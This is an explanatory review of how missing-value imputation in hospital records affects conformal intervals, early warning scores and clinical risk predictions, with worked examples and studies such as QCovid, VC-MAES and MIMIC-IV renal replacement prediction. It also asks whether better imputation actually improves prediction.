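The guaranteed coverage is also an average over patients. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) studied intervals for an outcome predicted from incomplete records. They proved that overall coverage holds for almost any imputer and any missingness mechanism, but found that it can be too low for patients with certain patterns of gaps. To address this, they hide extra values in the held-out records during calibration. Checking every pattern separately is hard because 35 variables can be present or missing in about 34 billion combinations. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) obtained narrower intervals by reweighting the held-out records after multiple imputation. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) covers all patterns with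 a more scalable method, but its guarantee for them is only approximate.

Exchangeability often fails in hospital data. Successive hours of one stay are related, which is why the procedure above uses one value per patient. Equipment and testing habits also change, so errors from 2012 may not represent those of 2022. *SPLICE* (2026) fills gaps in electricity-demand data using adaptive conformal intervals, which widen after a true value falls outside and narrow after one falls inside. They are designed to reach the right coverage in the long run without assuming exchangeability. But the method requires the true value afterwards, which is never available for a lactate that nobody measured.

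### Values that nobody measured

Researchers can hide only values that a hospital measured, so a test on hidden values shows how well the imputer does on measured values, but the imputer's purpose is to fill in unmeasured ones. Under MCAR there is no difference between the two. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) explains what happens to conformal intervals under the other missingness mechanisms.

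Under MAR, the measured values can be reweighted to represent the missing ones. Suppose doctors order a lactate for 80 of 100 unstable patients and 20 of 100 stable ones, and the record shows who is unstable. Then 80% of the measured values come from unstable patients, but only 20% of the missing ones do. Weighting each measured value from a stable patient by 80/20 = 4 and each one from an unstable patient by 20/80 = 0.25 gives the measured values the same mix of patients as the missing ones. Weighted conformal intervals keep their guarantee if the hospital knows the probability of testing for each kind of patient. In practice, the hospital has to estimate these probabilities, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

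Under MNAR, no reweighting based on the record is enough. According to Yang and colleagues, a hide-and-compare test selects the right distribution exactly when, among patients with the same other recorded values and the same other gaps, the chance that a value was measured does not depend on the value itself. This condition fails when doctors order a lactate test because a patient looks mottled but don't record the mottling.

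Coverage among tested patients can differ greatly from coverage for the whole group. Suppose a hospital tested 60% of a group of patients and the 90% intervals contain exactly 90% of the tested patients' values. Coverage among the untested 40% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so coverage for the whole group could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

Tests with simulated MNAR gaps show how an imputer performs under a particular missingness rule, but not whether doctors follow that rule. Hossain and Milani could test MNAR because they started from complete data and chose the rule that removed the values. Giesa and colleagues made missingness depend on the size of the hidden values, but they had to assume the form of that relationship because the real records don't show why values were missing. *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random* (2026) likewise concludes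 that artificially hidden data alone cannot reveal the distribution of the values that are really missing.

Lee and colleagues show that an instrumental variable can help. Such a variable affects whether a value is measured but is unrelated to the value itself among patients with the same recorded characteristics. In their example, some survey interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take an HIV test, but the choice of interviewer is unrelated to who is infected. In a hospital, the doctor on duty might be such a variable if some doctors order lactate tests more readily than others and the rota is unrelated to how ill the patients are.

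If one doctor tests 95% of similar patients, the measured results alone can be enough to build an interval that contains the values of 90% of that doctor's patients, whatever the untested 5% would have shown. The same interval then works for similar patients of other doctors. If the instrument (here, the doctor) reveals less of the distribution than the target coverage, any method with a valid guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average width. Lee and colleagues tested their method on wages and self-reported heights, so its value for hospital records is still unknown.

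The most direct solution is to collect a different test set. *not-MIWAE* (2020) points out that under MNAR, an ordinary test set has the same bias as the training set, and that a fair test needs a sample whose gaps don't depend on the missing values. For lactate, a hospital could randomly select patients whose doctors had decided not to test them, and measure their lactate anyway. With 100 such results, the standard error of a 90% coverage estimate would be three percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious failure. However, these patients would undergo blood tests that their doctors didn't think they needed.

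## How an imputation error reaches a risk score and a decision

Tests that hide known values measure an imputer's error in units such as mmHg or mmol/L, but that error's effect on a patient depends on the steps that follow. Software turns the filled record into derived features, such as the average or slope of a vital sign over two hours. The downstream model converts these features into a risk, and an alarm sounds if the risk exceeds a threshold. Staff then decide whether to act, and their decision affects what they measure next.

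### Derived features and points

Suppose the last of five hourly blood pressures is imputed 10 mmHg too high. The five-hour average is then 2 mmHg too high, and the fitted slope is too high by 2 mmHg per hour, so a patient whose pressure is falling at that rate looks stable. The same error in the middle hour would change the average by as much but would not change the slope. The lowest pressure of the day is a riskier feature, because imputation can completely miss a brief drop inside a gap.

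van Rossum, Alves da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring*, measured these effects in 52 surgical patients who wore wireless sensors. They hid stretches of 5 to 60 minutes and filled them with five methods. With linear interpolation, the median error in the two-hour heart-rate slope grew from 0.05 beats per minute per hour for the shortest gaps to 0.8 for the longest. Some methods did harm. Filling a gap with the average of the previous hour made the two-hour average and slope less accurate than leaving the gap out, and so did carrying the last value forward through the longest gaps.

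They also converted the two-hour averages into points on an early warning score, which gives points for each abnormal vital sign. Staff call for help when the total is high enough. Filled values changed the points in 1–2% of simulations for heart rate and temperature, 2–7% for breathing rate and 2–8% for oxygen saturation. Increases were about as common as decreases, but the researchers had placed the gaps at random, and real gaps may change the points more often in one direction.

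An imputation error changes the score only if it moves the value into a different band. A heart rate of 101 to 110 scores one point and 111 to 129 scores two, so if the true rate is 112, imputing 109 lowers the score by one point, while imputing 127 does not change it.

### From an input error to a risk error

Most machine-learning models produce a smoother risk than a points system. Let f(*x*) be the risk when the missing value is *x* and the rest of the record is fixed. If the filled value is wrong by *e*, then

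f(*x* + *e*) − f(*x*) ≈ f′(*x*) × *e*

The error in the risk score is approximately the error in the input *x* multiplied by the slope of the risk curve. If *x* enters the model through a derived feature, the error is also multiplied by the slope of that feature with respect to *x*. For example, a five-hour average passes on one fifth of the error in a single hour's value.

Consider a model that predicts deterioration from the missing mean blood pressure in the earlier example, where the imputer's point estimate was 67 mmHg:

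logit(risk) = −2.2 − 0.10(*x* − 67)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, risk/(1 − risk). At 67 mmHg the risk is 10.0%. The slope of a logistic model is its coefficient times risk × (1 − risk), which here is −0.10 × 0.10 × 0.90 = −0.009. Each mmHg of error changes the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. For a patient with a risk of 1%, the same error would change the risk by only 0.1 points.

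The formula works only for small errors because the risk curve bends. The bend also means that pressure errors of the same size in opposite directions have unequal effects on the risk. If the true pressure is 58, the formula puts the risk at 67 about 8 points too low, but the true risk is 21.4%, so the error is 11.4 points. If the true pressure is 76, the true risk is 4.3%, so the risk at 67 is 5.7 points too high.

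### The average risk is not the risk at the average

The imputer's distribution for this pressure had a mean of 67 mmHg and an SD of 8.4 mmHg. The SD included the noise and the uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the distribution is normal and the alarm threshold is a risk of 12%. The table shows the risk at several points of the distribution.

| Percentile of the missing pressure | Pressure (mmHg) | Risk |
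|---|---|---|
| 5th | 53.2 | 31% |
| 25th | 61.3 | 16% |
| 50th | 67.0 | 10% |
| 75th | 72.7 | 6% |
| 95th | 80.8 | 3% |

The point estimate gives a risk of 10.0% and no alarm. But the patient's risk, given what the record contains, is the average over all the pressures the patient might have:

P(deterioration | *o*) = ∫ f(*x*) p(*x* | *o*) d*x* = E[f(X)]

This comes to 12.4%, so the alarm should sound. The difference comes from the curvature, as a second approximation shows:

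E[f(X)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ) σ²

Here μ is 67, σ is 8.4 and f″(μ) is 0.00072, so the last term adds 2.5 percentage points, close to the exact 2.4. A logistic curve bends upwards below a risk of 50% and downwards above it. Most alarm thresholds are well below 50%, so a point estimate tends to understate the risk near them.

This works only if the variance includes every source of uncertainty. If the imputer included only the uncertainty about its weights, the SD would be 5.9 mmHg and the average risk 11.2%, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

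The 12% threshold corresponds to a pressure of 64.9 mmHg. The true pressure has a 40% chance of being lower, so about 40% of random completions of the record would trigger the alarm. A majority vote among the completions would not trigger it, even though the average risk is above the threshold, because a vote does not account for how high the risk is in the worst cases. The central 90% of the risks runs from about 3% to 31%. Multiplying the slope by the SD would instead give a range from −2% to 22%, so it is safer to run each completed record through the model.

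Averaging is correct only if f is the risk for patients whose pressure is known. A model trained on filled values may already have learned that about 12.4% of patients with a filled value of 67 deteriorate, so averaging again would count the uncertainty twice. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, tested such mismatches in 600 simulated scenarios. When they filled gaps with a fixed regression at the time of use, models developed with any other method were less well calibrated. They conclude that a model that will be used on data with missing values needs the same imputation method during development and validation.

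### When the average risk is enough

Suppose staff can only act or not act. Acting on a patient who would deteriorate brings a benefit *b*, and acting on one who would not has a cost *c*. If the risk is *r*, the expected gain from acting is

*b* × *r* − *c* × (1 − *r*)

This is linear in *r*, so its average over the completed records depends only on the average risk. Acting is worthwhile when that average exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). A 12% threshold means the benefit is about 7.3 times the cost. A patient with a measured pressure and a risk of 12.4% therefore calls for the same action as one whose risk could be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

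The spread matters when staff can also measure the pressure, wait for the next reading or refer the patient for an examination. In the example, a new reading has a 60% chance of bringing the risk below the threshold and sparing the patient an unnecessary intervention. Repeating a reliable measurement would rarely change the decision.

The argument also assumes that the benefit of treatment depends only on whether the patient would deteriorate. A drug that raises blood pressure may help at 55 mmHg and harm at 80, so deciding whether to give it requires the distribution of the patient's possible blood pressures as well as the average risk.

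### Errors that occur together

With several filled values, the risk error is approximately the sum of each input error *e*ⱼ times its slope *s*ⱼ. If σⱼ is the SD of each input error, the variance is

Var(risk error) ≈ Σ *s*ⱼ² σⱼ² + 2 Σ *s*ⱼ *s*ₖ Cov(*e*ⱼ, *e*ₖ)

where the second sum covers each pair of filled values once.

Suppose the model in the example uses the average pressure over four hours, and all four values are missing. Each is imputed with a mean of 67 mmHg and an SD of 8.4. If the errors were independent, the four-hour average would have an SD of 4.2 and the average risk would be 10.6%. But an imputer whose estimate is too high at one hour is usually too high at the next. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of hours, the SD is 7.7 and the average risk is 12.1%, which is high enough to trigger the alarm that would wrongly stay silent if the errors were treated as independent.

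Errors in different variables can also reinforce each other. If a patient deteriorates during a gap, an imputer may fill in a heart rate that is too low and a blood pressure that is too high, and both errors lower the estimated risk. Van Rossum and colleagues warn that several vital signs often go missing together because they rely on the same sensor or connection. To capture these effects, the imputer has to draw whole records rather than imputing each variable separately.

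### Errors in one direction

Random errors partly cancel over many patients, but systematic errors do not. In the earlier lactate example, half of the tested patients had high lactate, but perhaps only five of the 40 untested patients did. Suppose the risk of deterioration is 30% with high lactate and 5% with normal lactate. An imputer trained on the tested patients would give each untested patient an average risk of 17.5%, instead of the correct 8.1%. With a threshold of 12%, all 40 would trigger an alarm. Averaging over the imputer's distribution doesn't correct this error, because the distribution is wrong.

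*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) produced a similar error in VC-MAES, a commercial early warning score that rates ward patients from 0 to 100. VC-MAES normally replaces a missing result with the patient's last one, or with a normal value if there is no earlier result. In 6,039 hospital encounters, more than 80% of the patients who did not deteriorate had no lactate result, compared with 7% of those who did.

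The researchers replaced the default values with random values near the average for tested patients. The mean score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 among patients who did not deteriorate, but barely changed among those who did. With the threshold set to catch 80% of deteriorations, the false-alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 21.7%. It rose even though the researchers drew the replacement values separately for patients who later deteriorated and those who did not, using outcomes that would not be known when a score is calculated. However, the score was designed around normal defaults, so part of the change may come from giving the model unfamiliar inputs.

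Assuming that a missing value is normal is often reasonable. Intensive-care units use the SOFA score to rate organ failure. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* reports that bilirubin, the score's measure of liver function, is the value most often missing, usually because the clinician assumes it is normal. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) scored missing organ values as normal on the first day. The liver value was missing in 27.7% of 29,820 admissions.

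Each additional SOFA-2 point multiplied the odds of death within 30 days by 1.35. If a patient's true liver score was 2 but was recorded as 0 by default, a risk of about 17% would appear as 10%. The actual error is probably smaller, since liver points were among the weakest predictors of death. The default may be accurate for most patients but still miss liver failure in a few.

On ordinary wards, missing values can be a sign of either a well patient or a sicker one. *Evaluation of the Initial General Ward Early Warning Score* suggests that nurses may leave the level of consciousness blank because the patient is alert. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite pattern in 16,795 sets of observations from surgical patients. Values that should have triggered an alert appeared in 15.1% of sets that lacked a vital sign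 or some of the points, compared with 7.6% of complete sets. Staff also more often failed to record an alerting score when the set was incomplete (39% against 30%). Filling such gaps with normal values would leave out any points that the missing signs should have added.

### When the pattern of gaps changes

A model also learns what missing values usually mean at the hospital that supplied its training data. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives an example from a US healthcare provider. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on record, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly with no change in the patients.

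Zhou and colleagues prove that, after such a change, a linear model can do worse than always predicting the average. Their algebra fits a drug that raises blood pressure. In standardised units, suppose that

pressure = 3 × dose + noise

severity = 3 × dose − pressure + noise

where the dose and each noise term have a variance of 1. A model trained on complete records learns the second equation. If a new hospital's software doesn't transmit the dose and the model receives zero, the average dose, patients whose pressure looks good only because of the drug appear well. The mean squared error is then 3² + 1 = 10, while predicting the average severity for everyone would give an error of only 2.

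Giving the model the mask solves the problem if values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on variables always recorded. Zhou and colleagues show that in these cases the best prediction from the values and the mask stays the same, although a model too simple to learn that prediction may still need retraining.

The mask doesn't solve the problem when doctors choose whom to test based on signs that nobody records. Suppose 20% of patients have a lactate test, and 10% of those tested and 1% of the others deteriorate. A model that uses the mask learns to associate a missing lactate result with low risk. If the laboratory analyser then breaks down for a night, the model gives every patient a risk of about 1%, although the average risk is still 2.8%.

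The missingness mechanism can also change because the model goes into use. Tsvetanova and colleagues point out that gaps related to the outcome are missing at random (MAR) during development, when researchers know the outcome, but become missing not at random (MNAR) at the bedside because the outcome is not yet known. In their simulations, refitting the imputation models to the new data reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

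Developers can also choose the wrong model when the pattern of missing values in testing differs from the pattern in use. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) compared classifiers on 64 datasets. Choosing a classifier under the wrong pattern reduced balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, by 1.14 percentage points overall and by 2.46 points when 30% of the values were missing. The pattern itself had a much larger effect, as even the best available classifier did 11.1 points worse when values were missing in blocks than when single points were missing.

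### When a reassuring value delays the test

Early warning scores influence which measurements staff take next. According to *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, the total score directs staff to the next step, such as more frequent monitoring or a review by a senior clinician. A filled value can therefore affect whether staff replace it with a measurement, although none of the studies described here measured this effect.

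The invented patient's lactate of 1.8 from hour 0 stays in the record until the next test. Suppose staff have a 30% chance each hour of ordering a lactate test when the risk is above the alarm threshold and a 5% chance when it is below. If the filled value keeps the risk below the threshold, the average wait for a test is 20 hours instead of about three. A filled value that is too high would raise the alarm and prompt the test that corrects it, so falsely reassuring values tend to last longer than falsely alarming ones.

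The delay also keeps evidence of the error out of the hospital's new records, because a test that nobody ordered produces no result. Retraining the imputer on those records could then reinforce the original mistake.

Clinical judgement can interrupt this cycle. In the study by Clifton and colleagues, staff sometimes recorded an alerting score that the vital signs did not justify. The next set of observations correctly triggered an alert in 17 of 116 such cases (14.7%), compared with 4.2% after a correctly scored set with no alert. The researchers infer that staff noticed deterioration before the score did. They warn that relying too much on the score could override staff concern.

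### Documented cases in deployed scores

In the clearest documented case, England's health service used a risk calculator called QCovid in February 2021 to find people who should shield, meaning take extra precautions against COVID-19. According to NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, a missing body mass index (BMI) was set to 31, which is in the obese range, and a missing sex or ethnicity was set to the one with the highest risk. A missing postcode was given the average deprivation score.

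NHS Digital states that these defaults probably overestimated some people's risk and that some may have received advice to shield because of them. It chose this approach to avoid missing people at high risk. According to *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*, a report in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), about 430,000 patients had at least one default value. The exercise added 1.7 million people to the shielding list.

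The sources do not show how many people crossed the threshold only because of a default. NHS Digital told Pulse that a single default was "highly unlikely" to be enough to put someone over it. GPs could see in the patient's record whether the calculation had used a default, and could remove the patient from the list.

The defaults combined an estimate with a decision about which mistake was worse. Judging from the method, two people with the same true risk could therefore receive different advice because one had an incomplete record. Another way to be cautious would have been to average over the plausible values and lower the threshold for everyone.

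The evidence from other deployed tools is weaker:

- **A hospital warning system.** *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System* describes hourly scores that sent alerts to doctors' phones. Its authors list the arbitrary replacement of missing consciousness data as a limitation. They do not report any alert that this changed. If the replacement made a drowsy patient appear alert, the score would have been too low, but that is an inference.
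- **A COVID-19 survival calculator.** Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, report that triage and ward teams at a New York health system used their calculator extensively, and that the original version was developed with mean imputation. They do not report whether filled values changed any decisions. For a new version, they propose showing clinicians the average risk and its range over five imputations. If the five are independent draws, a sixth would fall inside that range only two thirds of the time.
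- **A nausea predictor in Utrecht.** Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, describe software that estimated the risk of nausea after surgery while the patient was under anaesthetic. The type of operation was often missing, so the software estimated it from the surgical department. By the published formula, a 50-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has no history of nausea or motion sickness, stays overnight and receives an inhaled anaesthetic has a risk of 61% after abdominal surgery. Leaving out the type of operation would reduce this to 50%. These figures follow from the formula and do not describe an actual patient.

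The Utrecht studies also show that the effect of a risk score depends on how the software presents it to staff. When the software displayed only the probability, anaesthetists gave more preventive drugs, but nausea did not become less common. When it also recommended a treatment, nausea decreased, although this study compared periods before and after the change and was not randomised. An imputation error would probably also have more effect if the software recommended a treatment than if it displayed only a number for doctors to weigh themselves.

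A better-known failure had a different cause. Faults in British GP software, reported in 2016, led to incorrect scores from QRISK2, which predicts heart attacks and strokes. Up to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). The medicines regulator, the MHRA, attributed the errors to the mapping of medical codes. A health service letter published by Pulse explains that the fault could make scores wrong when the software filled in the form from the patient's record, but not when clinicians cleared the form and typed in the data themselves. The letter dates the possible errors back to 2009, so the case shows that wrong inputs can go unnoticed for years. It is not evidence about default values for missing data.

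## Does better imputation improve clinical prediction?

Evidence that more accurate imputation improves clinical predictions is weak, even though an error in a filled value can change a patient's risk score. With enough data, a flexible model can predict equally well from almost any filled values, and in most experiments simple imputation methods reduced predictive accuracy only slightly. The clearest evidence that better imputation does improve predictions comes from a July 2026 study of intensive-care patients.

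### Why accurate fills may be unnecessary

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) make the theoretical argument in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* They start from the best prediction any method could make from an incomplete record, E[Y | *o*, *m*], where Y is the outcome, *o* the observed values and *m* the mask. They then consider a two-step procedure in which a fixed rule fills the gaps and a model learns to predict Y from the filled record.

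They proved that, for almost every smooth filling rule, some function of the filled record makes exactly this best prediction. The rule can be as crude as filling in the same number for every patient. A learner flexible enough to find the best function for any kind of data will therefore approach the best prediction as the number of training patients grows. The result holds for all three missingness mechanisms, including missing not at random (MNAR).

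The proof relies on the model being able to distinguish filled values from measured ones. Suppose a record contains heart rate and lactate, and the rule fills every missing lactate with 2.0. On a graph of the two variables, all the untested patients lie on the line where lactate equals 2.0. If lactate is measured on a continuous scale, a measured result has zero probability of falling exactly on that line. The model can therefore learn separate risks for the two groups, such as 1% for untested patients and 8% for patients with a measured lactate near 2.0.

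With more variables, each pattern of gaps has its own line, plane or higher-dimensional surface. "Almost every" excludes rules that put two patterns on the same surface. For example, a rule might fill a missing standardised heart rate with the standardised lactate, and a missing lactate with the heart rate. Patients missing either value then lie on the same diagonal line, so the model can't determine which value was measured.

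Hospital data violate the assumption of a continuous scale. Laboratories usually report lactate to one decimal place, so many measured results are exactly 2.0, and a model cannot distinguish them from gaps filled with 2.0 by the value alone. Filling the gaps with an impossible value such as −1 would solve this, as would adding a missing indicator, an extra input that marks whether each value was observed.

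The theorem also does not specify how many patients the model needs. In the earlier blood-pressure example, a patient with a measured pressure of 67 mmHg had a 10.0% risk, while one with a filled value of 67 had a 12.4% risk because the true pressure was uncertain. The best model's prediction therefore has to jump between records that look almost identical. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that such jumps are generally unavoidable even if every fill is the exact conditional mean, and warn that learning them can take a very large number of records. Linear relationships are an exception, because the average risk across the possible values then equals the risk at their average.

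Their own simulations show that the quality of imputed values can still matter in large datasets. The researchers generated 100,000 training records with 50 variables, removed half the values, and trained neural networks on the completed records. Networks trained on exact conditional means came close to the best possible prediction in every setting, even though a network can't learn a function with a true jump. They conclude that conditional means make learning easier than simpler imputations do. The best practical method trained the imputation and prediction steps together.

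### How much better fills help on real data

In *Imputation for Prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) measured how much prediction improves with better imputation on 19 tabular datasets. They removed 20% or 50% of the values completely at random, the easiest case for imputation, to get a rough upper limit on the improvement.

The researchers used four imputers, ranging from one that fills gaps with the mean to missForest, which estimates each variable from the others with many decision trees. They combined each imputer with three prediction models, with and without indicators of which values were missing, for 24 pipelines. Two more pipelines gave the incomplete data directly to models that accept gaps. They ran all 26 pipelines on ten random splits of each dataset, then estimated how much prediction improved as imputation improved. They measured the accuracy of both imputation and prediction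 with R², the share of variation that the estimates explain.

Better imputation usually went with better prediction, but a gain of 0.1 in imputation R² rarely raised prediction R² by more than 0.01. For XGBoost, a widely used model that combines many decision trees and was the study's strongest predictor, the average slope (the change in prediction R² per unit change in imputation R²) was about 0.025 or less. When half the values were missing, the best imputer typically beat the mean fill by 0.3 in imputation R², which would raise XGBoost's prediction R² by at most about 0.0075 (0.3 × 0.025).

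Adding indicators of which values were missing further reduced the benefit of more accurate imputation. On a dataset of bicycle rentals with half the values missing, the indicators lowered the slope relating imputation accuracy to prediction performance from 0.23 to −0.01 for a simple neural network. They also improved prediction in general, which is surprising because when values are missing completely at random, the gaps contain no information about the outcome.

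Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that an indicator acts as a switch, which makes the jumps between measured and filled values easier to learn. To test this, they shuffled the indicators within each record, preserving the number of gaps but not their positions. The shuffled indicators worsened the neural networks' predictions and had no effect on XGBoost's. The benefit therefore came from knowing which values were filled.

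The researchers also repeated the experiments with gaps that were more likely at higher values, a form of MNAR, and better imputation helped even less. Without missingness indicators, it slightly harmed the performance of XGBoost and one of the neural networks on average, probably because a realistic fill is harder to recognise than a mean fill. Realistic imputed values can therefore hide useful information about which values were missing from the prediction model.

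These datasets are tables of separate records, with no gaps lasting for hours. Le Morvan and Varoquaux did not test neural time-series imputers, and they left random draws and multiple imputation, the methods that express uncertainty, to future work. They cite a benchmark on large health databases by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, in which no method did significantly better than filling in the mean and adding indicators for missing values.

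### Predicting bloodstream infections in Leuven

Gao and colleagues compared imputation methods for predicting bloodstream infections caused by central venous catheters, which are tubes placed in a large vein. They used 2012 and 2013 records from University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, covering 30,862 periods in which a patient had a catheter. Of these periods, 970 (3.1%) led to an infection. Each day, a regression model with 21 predictors estimated the risk of infection over the next seven days.

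The researchers split the hospital admissions at random 100 times, using two thirds for training and the rest for testing. They allowed only imputation methods that a hospital could apply to a single new patient. The table shows the highest daily AUROC, averaged over the 100 splits, for four of the approaches.

| Approach | Highest mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Regression imputation | 0.768 |
| Median fill (most common value for categories) | 0.776 |
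| Fixed fills with missing indicators | 0.782 |
| Mixed-effects model with missing indicators | 0.783 |

The mixed-effects model estimates each patient's trajectory from earlier measurements. When indicators were included, it raised the peak AUROC by only 0.001. Multiple imputation, with ten completed datasets and predictions pooled by Rubin's rules, did not perform best either. Including the outcome in its imputation models, as statisticians usually recommend, made no clear difference.

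*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) adds that multiple imputation can take a lot of computation when used for prediction. In Leuven, the simplest approach with indicators was also the fastest to impute.

The elaborate imputers failed even though the missing values could be estimated. For most variables, the random-forest imputer had less than half the squared error of a mean fill, but this improvement had little effect on the predicted infections.

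The theorem can't explain this result, because the Leuven team used a regression model with a largely fixed form, which is much less flexible than the theorem requires. A more likely explanation is that the imputed values mattered less to the prediction than the reasons the data were missing. Still, the differences are small and come from one hospital. The researchers also chose the 21 predictors using the same data, which may have made every method look slightly better than it would on new patients.

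### What a missing test reveals

Doctors usually have a reason for ordering a blood test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and doctors order a lactate test for 40 of them and for 190 of the other 950. The risk of deterioration is 17.4% (40/230) among tested patients and 1.3% (10/770) among untested patients, so knowing whether a test was ordered helps predict deterioration even before the result is available.

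Clinicians may decide whether to test a patient's lactate based on signs that nobody recorded, so even a perfect estimate of the untested patients' lactate would not replace the information in that decision.

For each type of blood test, Agniel and colleagues compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted survival three years later in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either was useful.

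White blood cell counts, which often rise during an infection, illustrate why. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher even among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors rarely order this test at 4 am unless a patient is ill. Whether the patient was in hospital explained only part of the difference.

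A missing test can be a sign of better or worse health, depending on the test. Having a test on record was associated with lower survival for 211 of the 272 tests, but with higher survival for 22, including cholesterol tests that doctors often order at routine check-ups. A model therefore has to learn separately what the absence of each test means. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, so a model that included diagnoses and drugs might gain less from the timing of tests.

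The same information becomes misleading when ordering habits change. If the hospital in the example adds lactate to every patient's admission blood tests, all 1,000 patients will have a result. A model that relies only on the indicator will give each of them a risk of 17.4%, although the average risk is still 5%. The broken analyser in the earlier example instead made every patient appear low-risk.

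Gao and colleagues describe a real change of this kind. After 2017, doctors in Leuven rarely ordered tests for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, so a predictor in the study's model would have been missing much more often. The researchers also warn that making nurses tick a box after every routine check could remove the information a blank entry used to carry. Their random splits drew training and test patients from the same two years, so the study does not show that the advantage of indicators would last.

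Agniel and colleagues caution that a model built on ordering patterns might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied its data, and would need updating as care changes. A hospital that uses missingness indicators should therefore monitor how often staff order each test, as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

### A case where better estimates helped

The strongest evidence for better imputation comes from *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues, 2026). They estimated 18 laboratory values, including lactate, potassium and creatinine, every hour for intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. They used a separate XGBoost model for each value, with vital signs, drugs, fluids, ventilator settings and earlier blood results as inputs. To imitate live use, they gave the models none of these blood results from the current or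 previous hour.

The models' estimates had a lower mean absolute error than carrying the last value forward, by an average of 33% for the nine blood-gas values and 19% for the nine metabolic values. The researchers then combined these estimates with the measurements using a Kalman filter, which updated a running estimate each hour and gave more weight to the measurements.

The researchers tested the hourly estimates by training a recurrent network to predict, from the first 12 hours of each stay, whether the patient would later need renal replacement therapy, which uses a machine to do the work of the kidneys. One version of the network received laboratory values carried forward, and the other received the hourly estimates. The researchers trained both on stays from before 2020 and tested them on other stays from that period and on stays from 2020 to 2022. The Brier score in the table is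 the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Test period | Laboratory values | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2019 | Last value carried forward | 0.923 | 0.343 | 0.068 |
| 2008–2019 | Hourly estimates | 0.951 | 0.419 | 0.057 |
| 2020–2022 | Last value carried forward | 0.878 | 0.313 | 0.053 |
| 2020–2022 | Hourly estimates | 0.944 | 0.459 | 0.052 |

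These gains are much larger than any difference in the Leuven study, and they are unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two AUROCs do not overlap in either period. The advantage also grew in the later period, when the pandemic had changed the patients and their care.

The choice of outcome may partly explain this. Doctors decide on renal replacement therapy largely from laboratory trends, so accurate laboratory values should help more in predicting it than in predicting most other outcomes. The median interval between tests was about eight hours, so many patients would have only one or two results per test in the 12-hour window. Carrying those results forward shows almost no trend.

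The comparison also favoured the estimates in some respects. Mamandipoor and colleagues report no baseline network with missing indicators or the hours since each test, so it may have been unable to distinguish a fresh result from an old one. The imputation models also used summaries of the patient's earlier record. If the prediction network did not receive them, the estimates may have added useful information that has little to do with the true laboratory values. Giving the baseline the indicators, the hours since each test and the summaries would show how much of the gain came from better imputation.

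The study also provides no support for uncertainty-aware imputation in particular. The prediction network received hourly estimates, but the researchers do not describe giving it any measure of how uncertain those estimates were.

### Does the case against better imputation hold up?

Supporters of better imputation can object that an average AUROC does not show how predictions change for individual patients. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so doubling every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. It also changes little when the model makes a serious error in one patient. In a test set with 100 infections, moving one infected patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises the AUROC by 0.01, though even this is more than the 0.006 difference between the median fill and indicators in Leuven. Two imputers could therefore have nearly the same AUROC while giving many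 patients quite different risks.

However, the available results do not show that elaborate imputation corrects these hidden errors. Gao and colleagues also compared scaled Brier scores, which reflect both calibration and ranking, and found that fixed fills with indicators did best on every day. They conclude that indicators also improve calibration, but their detailed results are mixed. On most days from 5 to 12, the ratio of observed to predicted infections was closest to 1 with the median fill.

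The renal replacement study shows why calibration needs its own check. About 3.4% of patients in the earlier period needed the therapy. Giving every patient that same risk would produce a Brier score of 0.034 × 0.966 = 0.033, which is better than either network's score. In the later period, a constant risk of 4.1% would score 0.040, also better than either network. The networks ranked patients well, and better imputation improved that ranking, but their predicted risks were still too inaccurate to use as probabilities, probably because the researchers oversampled patients who needed the therapy during training.

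Neither study measured how much an individual patient's predicted risk depended on the imputer. Researchers could test this by hiding a measured value, imputing it, and comparing the risk predicted from the measured value with the risk predicted from the imputed one.

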